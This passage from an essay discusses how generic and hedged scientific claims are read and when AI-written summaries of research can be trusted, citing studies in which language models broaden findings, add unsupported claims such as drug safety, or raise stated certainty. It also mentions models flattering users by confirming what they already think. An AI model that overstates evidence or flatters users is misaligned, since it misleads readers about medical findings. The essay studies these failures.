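The detailed version of the drug sentence gives an average, so we can't tell from it how many patients benefit. Suppose pressure falls by 25 points in 40% of patients and doesn't change in the rest. The average fall is 10 points, but most patients don't benefit. The short version, "the drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65", is even less definite because it is a generic, a general statement without a quantity word such as "most" or "all". Generics are common in research papers. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* cites a study that found at least one in the title, highlights or abstract of 89% of the psychology articles it examined.

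Generics, such as "people benefit from X", allow exceptions, but not at any fixed rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that we accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", although over 90% of humans are. So no set percentage of patients has to benefit for "people benefit from X" to be true. It can mean that some, many or all people benefit.

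Theorists disagree about what generics mean. One view, which Cohen (2022) calls inductivist in *Genericity*, is that a generic is true if enough individuals have the property. This leaves open how many are enough. According to Lemeire, Cohen earlier proposed more than half of the relevant individuals. For "birds lay eggs", the relevant birds are only those that have some way of producing offspring. Lemeire objects that this doesn't fit a title like "Americans overestimate social class mobility". The study compared the average American estimate with the true level, and didn't examine how likely any particular American was to overestimate.

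Lemeire proposes instead that a scientific generic picks out a property that helps make a category useful to a particular discipline. Its quantitative implications then vary by discipline. In social psychology it may be a claim about an average, while in physics "sound waves carry gravitational mass" covers every sound wave. If this is right, readers need to know a field's habits to understand what its generics imply, and a newcomer may well take the title about Americans to mean that most of them overestimate.

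Generics are also easy to defend. Lemeire, in *Falsifying generic stereotypes*, argues that they can be true in a statistical way, like "American barns are red", or in a causal way, like "sharks attack bathers", which is true although few sharks ever do. A speaker challenged on one reading can retreat to the other. If you show that most coffee drinkers sleep well, someone defending "coffee drinkers sleep badly" can reply that coffee still keeps some people awake. If you then show that coffee has no such effect, they can say that coffee drinkers sleep worse anyway, for whatever reason. Lemeire advises denying both readings at once. Writers can avoid the problem by stating which reading they mean.

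*Difference is resource, not failure* draws on Austin to argue that much of the debate about generics "fetishizes" the distinction between true and false. That may be a fair complaint about everyday talk and stereotypes, but someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know what would count against the claim that it works.

### How people and language models read generics

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether different readers interpret scientific generics the same way. They surveyed 192 laypeople, with at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, starting a new chat for every response.

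Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests", and each participant saw only one version of each. They rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to do something with it, such as read more or share it.

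Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. Laypeople did rate generics higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did on most measures, but both models gave even higher ratings. The table shows each group's difference from laypeople, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group rating the generics | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
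| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not statistically significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. DeepSeek was closer to the humans, choosing "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

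There were no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. Statins do reduce heart attacks, so a model that rates that claim as highly credible hasn't made a mistake. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings. The participants saw each conclusion without its article, and the first scale may not separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the reader thinks it holds. The 50 responses from each model are also repeated runs of one program, so they are a poor guide to other models. But even with no errors, a scientist's generic sentence can leave a layperson with a broader belief than another scientist would form, and a model that reads generics broadly may restate them broadly. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that models often replace qualified claims with generics when they summarise.

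Grammar only partly explains why readers overgeneralise. Participants overall rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, but laypeople still took them to apply well beyond the people studied. In *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review recent studies that cast doubt on the idea that generics are especially likely to make people overgeneralise. Changing "lowers" to "lowered" is worth doing for accuracy, but it probably won't stop many readers from generalising.

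### "May", "could" and the quality of the evidence

Cautious wording can make a sentence harder to check. In ordinary English, "the drug may lower blood pressure" means roughly that nothing we know rules it out. The sentence is true before anyone runs a trial, and it stays true after most trials with disappointing results. One participant in the study by Peters and colleagues complained that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

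"Could" can also be read so that "the drug could slow memory loss" means the drug does so in some people under some conditions. Good evidence from one group of patients would confirm this claim, but no failed trial would refute it, because researchers can always try another dose or another kind of patient.

GRADE gives "may" a fixed meaning. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) assigns wording to each level. With high certainty a drug "reduces" an outcome, with moderate certainty it "probably reduces" it, and with low certainty it "may reduce" it. With very low certainty, reviewers write that the effect is uncertain. The paper's example of low certainty is a review of whether waiving surgical fees leads more people to have cataract surgery. Uptake nearly doubled, but the confidence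 interval ran from a 14% increase to more than a tripling, and the evidence was partly indirect. Reviewers following this scheme would write that waiving fees "may increase" uptake, because "increases" would overstate the finding.

Under this convention, a "may" sentence can be wrong, for instance if the evidence is strong. But the reader has to know that the writer is following the convention. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, most of whom worked on review methods, and some pointed out that "may" can be read as "may or may not". Someone who finds "may" in a chatbot's summary usually can't tell which sense applies.

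Statements about the quality of evidence are about studies rather than drugs. "There is moderate-certainty evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure" is true if a correct rating of the existing studies comes out as moderate. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five main things to consider:

- bias in the studies
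- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, for example because the patients differed from those the question is about
- imprecision
- publication bias, which arises when some results never get published.

A sceptic can check a statement that rates the evidence for a drug by looking up the studies and redoing the rating, though reviewers have found some of the judgements difficult. The statement can be true even if the drug doesn't work. It also needs a date, since a new trial can change the rating without showing that the earlier one was wrong.

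A sentence that reports certainty must also specify what the certainty is about. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which put the benefit at 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so imprecision gives no reason to doubt that the drugs save some lives. If the question is whether the benefit is large enough to be important, certainty goes down with a threshold of 10 deaths, because the interval includes smaller reductions, but not with a threshold of 5. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes an older definition, which treats high certainty as confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate. The choice of definition matters for the invented drug, whose true effect of 5 points is well above zero but far from the doctors' 10. A summary that mentions only "high-quality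 evidence" or "promising evidence" leaves out both the threshold and the definition, and without a scale it is hard to see what could count against "promising".

### Causal hypotheses

"The drug will slow memory loss in people with high blood pressure" is true if they lose less memory with the drug than they would have lost without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, so researchers assign people to groups at random and compare the averages. Finding that people who take the drug have better memories isn't enough, because people who take their pills regularly may be healthier anyway.

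The claim can be true even if the drug doesn't work for everyone. *Generic Causation* makes the same point about "smoking causes cancer", which doesn't mean that all smoking causes cancer. But a causal claim still needs a comparison, and different comparisons can test different claims. If patients on the drug do better than patients on a placebo, the benefit might come only from lower blood pressure. To find out whether the drug has some further effect on memory, researchers would have to compare it with another drug that lowers blood pressure equally well. If a model proposes the hypothesis without naming a comparison, it is unclear whether the claim is that the drug helps memory at all or that it helps beyond lowering blood pressure.

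A causal claim can be too vague to test. "The drug plays a role in healthy ageing" specifies no outcome, direction or time limit, so almost any result would fit it. A version that could turn out to be false is "Over three years, patients on the drug will lose at least 2 fewer points on a standard memory test than patients on a placebo."

### Do experts fill in the gaps?

One reply is that scientists write loosely too, and it does little harm because their colleagues know what they mean. A cardiologist who reads "statins reduce heart attacks" doesn't conclude that every patient will benefit. Loose wording can also be useful. Lemeire notes that physicists don't yet know the precise conditions under which sound waves carry gravitational mass, and by using a generic they can agree that it happens without settling when. Dang and Bright, in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified,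 or Believed by their Authors*, argue that researchers may properly publish conclusions they don't believe. On that view, colleagues may read a paper's bold final sentence as a proposal rather than a fact.

The results from Peters and colleagues give this reply some support, because psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did. But if experts silently added the missing qualifications, they should have rated the generic and qualified versions about the same. When the wording changed from generic to past tense, both groups of experts lowered their ratings of how widely a finding applied by more than laypeople did, with an extra drop of 0.49 points for psychologists and 0.24 for biomedical researchers. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts notice the broader claim and distrust it. The evidence is weaker for hedged wording, where only the psychologists'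 extra drop was statistically significant.

Being an expert in another field may not be enough to judge how widely a generic applies. Scientists from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople in this judgment, although there were too few of them to be sure. People often turn to AI summaries for subjects they don't know well, which makes them the readers least able to fill in what a sentence leaves out.

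## When it is reasonable to trust a claim one has not checked

Scientists can't check most of what they rely on. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors reporting 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years between them collecting the data, and five groups in different places then analysed it. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. People who cite such a paper usually know even less, and Hardwig points out that most citations are appeals to authority.

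Hardwig uses the term epistemic dependence for believing a claim because someone else has evidence for it, and he thinks this can be perfectly rational. If B has good reasons to think that A has good evidence for a claim, for instance because A has done the necessary research, B can reasonably believe the claim without seeing the evidence or even being able to understand it. But B's reasons are about A and don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. However many people pass the claim along, it has to come from someone who has the evidence.

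A reader who trusts a summary of the invented blood-pressure trial is relying on the model that wrote it and the doctors who took the measurements. Nobody has studied whether the drug will slow memory loss, so a reader of that hypothesis has no measurements to rely on. Confidence in whoever proposed it, human or machine, may be a reason to test it, but hardly to believe it.

### Which grounds carry over to a model

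In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), and agreement from other experts.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of these, but it isn't obvious how a novice could tell whether an expert's past answers were right. Novices can still use track records because some claims get easier to judge with time. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably has expertise. A model can build a track record with its hypotheses in the same way, though slowly. Summaries are quicker to judge, since a researcher can have a model summarise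 papers she wrote and count the mistakes.

That record may not hold for other fields, longer papers or the next version of the model. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of using marks of credibility out of context, for purposes they don't suit, and that AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this. For example, a high score on a medical exam doesn't show that a model summarises drug trials well. A researcher who has noticed no errors in a year of use has also learned very little about the model's reliability if she never looked for errors.

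Agreement among sources is easy to overrate. Goldman analyses it with Bayes' rule. When a source X asserts a claim H, the odds in favour of H are multiplied by

P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

When a second source Y agrees, the odds change by a further factor of

P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to repeat X's false claims as X's true ones, this second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds for any number of people like Y, such as a thousand followers who believe whatever a guru says.

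Suppose a model asserts 90% of the true claims of some kind and 30% of the false ones. If a claim of that kind starts with a 50% probability of being true, the model's assertion raises it to 75%. Agreement from a second model with the same rates and fully independent errors would raise it to 90%. But if the second model repeats 90% of the first one's true claims and 80% of its false ones, its agreement raises the probability to only 77%. Different models may well share errors like this. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that systems trained on overlapping data for similar objectives may converge in their behaviour.

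Even independent models can rely on the same source. If three models' summaries of the hospital's paper all give a fall of 10 points, that is some evidence that the summaries are faithful, but no evidence that the doctors' figure is correct. To check the figure, a second trial would be much more useful than a summary from a fourth model.

Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A faithful summary will repeat any slant in the original. The model has no financial stake in the drug, but its developer has commercial interests, and training can produce something that works like a bias. Marchal and colleagues mention flattery that confirms what the user already thinks. A researcher who asks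 for "the evidence that this drug works" reveals which answer she hopes for. Journals ask authors to declare their funding, but there is no comparable declaration for tendencies a model acquired in training.

A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments may also notice that one answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman adds, cautiously, that quick and smooth answers may suggest mastery, but well-coached witnesses can give those too. This sign is nearly worthless with a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds, whether or not a good reply exists. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

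Questioning a model is still useful when the reader can check the answer. If a summary states that the drug works in people with severe kidney disease, she can ask the model for the passage that reports those patients. The paper contains no such passage, so searching it for whatever the model quotes will expose the mistake. A general question such as "are you sure?" gives her nothing to look up.

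### Does someone have to answer for the claim?

Some philosophers think that all this could at most justify relying on a model, as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks, but not trusting it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, explains why many philosophers think science needs trust as well as reliance. A scientist depends on her colleagues to be honest as well as competent, because she can't check everything they do. Peer review helps, but then she depends on the reviewers' honesty. Only people who can take responsibility for their actions qualify for this kind of trust, so a model, which can't take responsibility, doesn't qualify.

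The blog essay *Denotation Without Answerability* gives the example of a lawyer who filed a brief citing a case that a language model had invented. A court could punish the lawyer, who had a professional duty to find and read the case, but the model had no such duty and no licence that could be revoked.

People who are answerable for their claims can lose their reputation, so they have a reason to check before they speak and to correct themselves afterwards. With an AI summary, someone else has to be answerable. If a colleague forwards the summary and says she has compared it with the paper, you can trust her, at least about the comparison. If she forwards it without reading it, nobody has vouched for it, even though it came from her.

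But a belief can be justified without trust in this sense, as when we read a clock or a thermometer. Koskinen notes that some philosophers use a less demanding notion of trust that applies to machines too. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "trust" means, and a reader can decide whether to believe a summary without settling that part.

#### Is reliability enough?

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a view of computer simulations that they call computational reliabilism. Simulations run through far too many steps for anyone to follow. The view builds on Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. When a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, which isn't the case when a bad machine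 makes a good cup by luck.

On Durán and Formanek's version, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. Ordinary reliabilism stops there, and doesn't ask whether anyone has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources:

- verification (does the program correctly solve the equations it is meant to solve?) and validation (do its results match the world?)
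- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which is rather weak by itself.

Durán has since extended the approach to algorithms more broadly. Under this approach, a summary's author need not be open to questioning or blame, as long as the process that produced the summary is reliable. Researchers can validate that process by comparing a sample of its summaries with the papers. They can test robustness by rewording the request or switching models, though the resulting summaries may agree only because they share the same errors. Verification is hard to apply, because no set of equations defines the correct summary of a paper.

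The reader also has to know which process produced the summary. A model may summarize short trial reports reliably when it has the full text but not when it works from memory. If she finds a summary in a shared folder and can't tell which model wrote it, what it was asked or which documents it was given, she can't match it to any track record. Even if it came from an excellent system, she has no reason to think it did.

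#### Koskinen's objection and the replies

Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well but thinks they leave out responsibility. Scientists often use instruments they don't understand, but Koskinen argues that in the past they could trust someone who did, such as the engineer who built the instrument. With many AI systems, even the developers can't fully follow how the system reaches a result, so scientists have nobody suitable to trust. Researchers once printed a small colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would notice that error, but might miss an equally bad one that looked more plausible. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how scientists can depend on such systems.

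Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen expects too much of a responsible person. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they don't fully understand what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Peters thinks developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He also worries that too much emphasis on opacity would let developers avoid that responsibility.

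Koskinen responded, and Peters then argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may be too demanding, since some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people. Another reply, *Of opaque oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample from scientific practice.

I think Peters is right about understanding, but the example of the child doesn't help someone deciding whether to believe a summary. Parents can be liable for a window their child breaks without being able to vouch for what the child says. Similarly, a developer may be responsible for a model in general without vouching for a particular sentence about a trial.

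Koskinen's worry is also less serious for summaries than for image classifiers. Koskinen accepts that human thinking is opaque, but points out that a scientific claim needs a public justification that doesn't depend on how anyone came up with it. For a summary's claim about its source, the source provides that justification. If the paper reports a fall of 10 points, a summary that says so is justified regardless of what happened inside the model. A synthesis is harder to justify, because the reader would also need to see how the system searched and why it left papers out. Koskinen sees no problem with using an opaque system to suggest hypotheses, provided researchers then justify them separately.

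#### Conditions for a trustworthy agent

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research set out what an AI agent would have to do to deserve epistemic trust, leaving aside whether it has beliefs or intentions. It should show competence in the relevant field, which includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. Its claims should be falsifiable and come with a trail showing the evidence, the tools it used, how it vetted its sources, and what would overturn the conclusion. It should also behave as an intellectually honest person would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and changing its mind when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues also want secure records of which agent produced what, and public procedures for correcting or retracting false outputs.

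The summary in the shared folder meets almost none of these conditions, but much of this can be fixed. Whoever saves it could add the name of the model, the date, the request, the paper, and the passage each sentence is based on. A reader could then find out most of what she would have asked the author. Getting errors corrected would still require a person or an organisation to receive the complaint and act on it.

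These conditions are sensible, but some are hard to meet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story rather than a record of how it reached the answer, and that explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much. So I would trust a list of passages the reader can open more than a model's description of how careful its reasoning was. Marchal and colleagues also work for a company that develops such models, which gives them an interest of the kind Goldman tells novices to look for, though their conditions would be demanding for that company too.

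### What 95% accuracy means for a whole report

Reliability is a rate, and rates can be misleading when a reader applies them to a long document. Suppose each statement in an AI-generated report has a 95% chance of being right, and the report contains 40 statements. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is right is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. On average there will be two errors. To have a 95% chance of an error-free report, each statement would need to be right about 99.87% of the time, which means one error in roughly 780 statements.

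Two errors in 40 statements may be tolerable for someone who only wants an overview. They matter much more if the statements are steps in an argument whose conclusion depends on all of them.

Errors in real reports probably aren't independent. If a model misreads a paper, it may get everything it writes about that paper wrong. The table shows what happens if errors cluster but each statement still has a 95% chance of being right.

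| How the errors arise | Chance that all 40 statements are right | Average number of errors in a report that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | 2.3 |
| By paper: the report covers eight papers, with five statements on each, and misreading a paper spoils all five | 66% | 5.9 |
| All together: one mistake, such as using the wrong document, spoils everything | 95% | 40 |

For the same overall error rate, a report is more likely to have no errors when errors cluster, but the reports that do have errors tend to have more of them. Clustering can also help a reader who checks, because finding one wrong statement about a paper is a reason to check the other statements about that paper.

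Now suppose she doesn't know the error rate, so she picks 20 statements at random from the system's output and finds that all of them are right. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *e*)²⁰. That falls to 5% when *e* is about 14%, so at 95% confidence she can rule out only error rates above 14%. The true rate may be far lower, but she would need 59 checks without finding an error to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

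This calculation applies to the system's error rate in general. If she only cares about one report of 40 statements, and she checks a random 20 and finds no errors, the other 20 could still contain as many as four errors at the same confidence level.

The sample also has to be random, because the opening sentences, or the claims that are easiest to look up, may be more accurate than the rest. Errors that cluster by paper reduce the number of independent checks. If she checks all five statements on each of four papers, and misreading a paper makes all five wrong, she has made only four independent checks. If all four find no errors, she still can't rule out that the model misreads half of all papers.

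### Why calibration matters more than the average

Whether a claim is worth checking depends on what would be lost if it were wrong. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. If a mistake would waste half an hour, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above one in three. If it would waste 40 hours in the laboratory, the chance need only be above 1 in 240. The reader therefore needs to know how likely this particular claim is to be wrong, which she can't learn from an average error rate over all claims.

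A well-calibrated model could. Among the statements to which it gives 90% confidence, about 90% would be right. Compare two models that each produce 200 statements for a reader who has time to check 40:

- Model A is 95% accurate but equally confident about everything. It makes 10 errors. Checking 40 statements at random will catch two of them on average, which leaves eight.
- Model B is only 90% accurate, but it gives 160 statements 99% confidence and the other 40 just 55%. It makes 20 errors, of which 18 are among the 40 doubtful statements. Checking those leaves two.

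The less accurate model leaves the reader with a quarter as many errors. Even if she had no time to check anything, she could ignore the 40 doubtful statements and have two errors in the remaining 160, a lower rate than Model A's.

A model's stated confidence has to be calibrated, but it also has to vary with how likely each statement is to be right. If 95% of Model A's statements were right and it put "95%" next to every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader still wouldn't know which statements to check.

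Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident, though the studies they cite for this date from 2020 to 2023 and tested much older systems. Scoring that rewards guessing, which Kalai and colleagues criticise, gives developers little reason to fix this overconfidence. A model can also be well calibrated overall but overconfident in one field, so a researcher would want to test it on questions like her own.

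She would also need to know whether the confidence is about what the paper reports or what the drug does. A model that has read the hospital's paper could reasonably be 99% confident that the doctors reported a fall of 10 points, but it should be much less confident that the drug has that effect. If the summary only puts "99%" beside "the drug lowers blood pressure by about 10 points", a reader is likely to take it as confidence in the drug's effect.

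## Tests of summaries against the papers they summarise

A summary of a single paper is the easiest kind of AI writing about science to check, because it can be compared with its source. Some summaries contain invented claims. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) cites a study of clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. A more common fault seems to be presenting a real finding as broader or more certain than it was in the paper.

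### The 2025 test of ten models

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarised 100 full medical articles.

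Two people read each text and looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", which gives no quantity
- the present tense ("the treatment is effective"), which goes beyond the patients in the study
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer the treatment.

A text with at least one of these counted as "generalised". A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and mostly agreed with the first two.

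One abstract in the set concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who took either of two weekly doses. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, and added a claim of safety that is not in the abstract's conclusion.

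Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the prompt. One asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, compared with only 20 of the abstracts themselves.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
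|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known figure, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, comes from subtracting those 20 abstracts from the results for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Matching each summary with its own abstract gives similar results. With the plain request, 71% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries added a broad conclusion that the abstract lacked, and 2% left out one that the abstract had.

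This measure can also miss broadening, because it records only whether a text contains at least one broad conclusion. Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 already contained one, so a summary of any of those could drop every remaining qualification without counting as broader.

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better when asked. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they acknowledge that this explanation is untested. The instruction may instead have been too vague, since it doesn't mention scope and a general claim such as "the drug lowers blood pressure" can be accurate.

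Six of the ten models produced significantly more generalised conclusions than the abstracts contained. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models didn't, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this reason. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of the medical abstracts contained twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Claude doesn't overgeneralise. Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That fits LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o but not ChatGPT-4.5, the newest GPT model tested, which did better than both of the GPT models before it. Newer models have since superseded all ten.

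#### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

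Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean that broad conclusions were nearly five times as common. People also broaden findings when they summarise them. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that ratio would put the models at 76%, less than twice the experts' rate. Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, still describes the chatbots as "nearly five times as likely" to generalise broadly. It also calls the models' conclusions "inaccurate", though the study didn't test their accuracy.

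### Is a broader summary a worse one?

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study counts any wording broader than the original text as an error, even when the broader claim is reasonable. Grawitch argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. People often read summaries to find out what results mean, which takes some generalising, and scientists also generalise in the discussion sections of their papers.

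Peters and Chin-Yee partly accept this. They agree that broad claims are sometimes justified and say that they measured only whether a summary's claims were broader than its source's. Their examples show how much the errors vary in seriousness. One abstract reported that adults with obesity who had weight-loss surgery developed fewer obesity-related cancers than those who didn't. DeepSeek kept the patients and the comparison and changed only the tense, writing that surgery "is associated with" fewer cancers. That alone probably won't change what many readers believe.

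Another abstract reported that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a leg was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "safe and effective", with "significant benefits" for saving limbs. That could mislead a doctor, because a procedure can go as planned without helping patients more than the alternatives. Both summaries count equally towards the 26–73%, so that range measures how often summaries broadened the wording but not how often they would mislead readers.

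The experts' summaries are evidence that summarising a paper doesn't have to mean broadening its claims. *Journal Watch* authors write for doctors who want to know what new results mean for their patients, yet they didn't generalise significantly more than the articles did. Writers in a university press office might well generalise more.

Grawitch's case is stronger when a writer adds background. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of their five collections consisted of news reports on scientific papers. The human reports scored below the models' average when the researchers checked each claim only against the paper, but their scores recovered when the researchers also checked outside sources. Liu and colleagues explain that human writers more often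 add true context on purpose, which a check against the paper alone counts as hallucination. But explaining what a placebo is doesn't change a trial's reported finding the way leaving out the placebo does.

### Reading only the abstract

Grawitch also thinks abstracts are a deliberately cautious standard. Thelwall (2026) found some evidence to the contrary in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*. Paywalls and copyright often keep models from the full text of papers, so they may have access only to the abstract. Thelwall gave about 34,000 full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The comparison uses only the roughly 14,000 articles that had ratings for all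 three sections.

In six of the journals, including those on healthcare, agronomy and electronics, the discussion got the lowest rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were rated about equally. If these ratings are right, authors in many fields express doubts in the discussion that they leave out of the abstract, so a model that reads only the abstract could summarise it accurately and still overstate the paper.

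Grawitch could still be right about breadth, because a discussion section can speculate widely while hedging every sentence. Thelwall didn't ask the model for any summaries. A single model read each whole article and rated all three sections together, and all the journals came from one publisher. The study therefore identifies a way caution can get lost, but doesn't measure how often this makes AI summaries overconfident.

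### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2025 test on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the test's three requests on a single paper, the one by Peters and Chin-Yee, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of broadening didn't reliably appear, but results from one paper are only anecdotal.

The closest study is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured changes in certainty rather than scope. They gave models 397 one-sentence scientific findings and asked for each as *The New York Times* might report it. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. The results for the largest model they tested from each of three developers differ a good deal:

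| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Newspaper style can't fully explain the bold claims, though it may encourage them. Belem and colleagues also had five smaller models summarise or reword 500 abstracts. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease.

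Judging certainty is difficult even for people. When 129 people compared the certainty of paired sentences, they agreed only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini matched their average judgement better than a typical participant did. Belem and colleagues haven't checked the judgements on whole abstracts against people, and they call those results initial evidence.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended temperature 0 for important work because they found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. But that setting may not keep summaries from overstating certainty. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at 0 than at a higher setting, mostly towards greater certainty.

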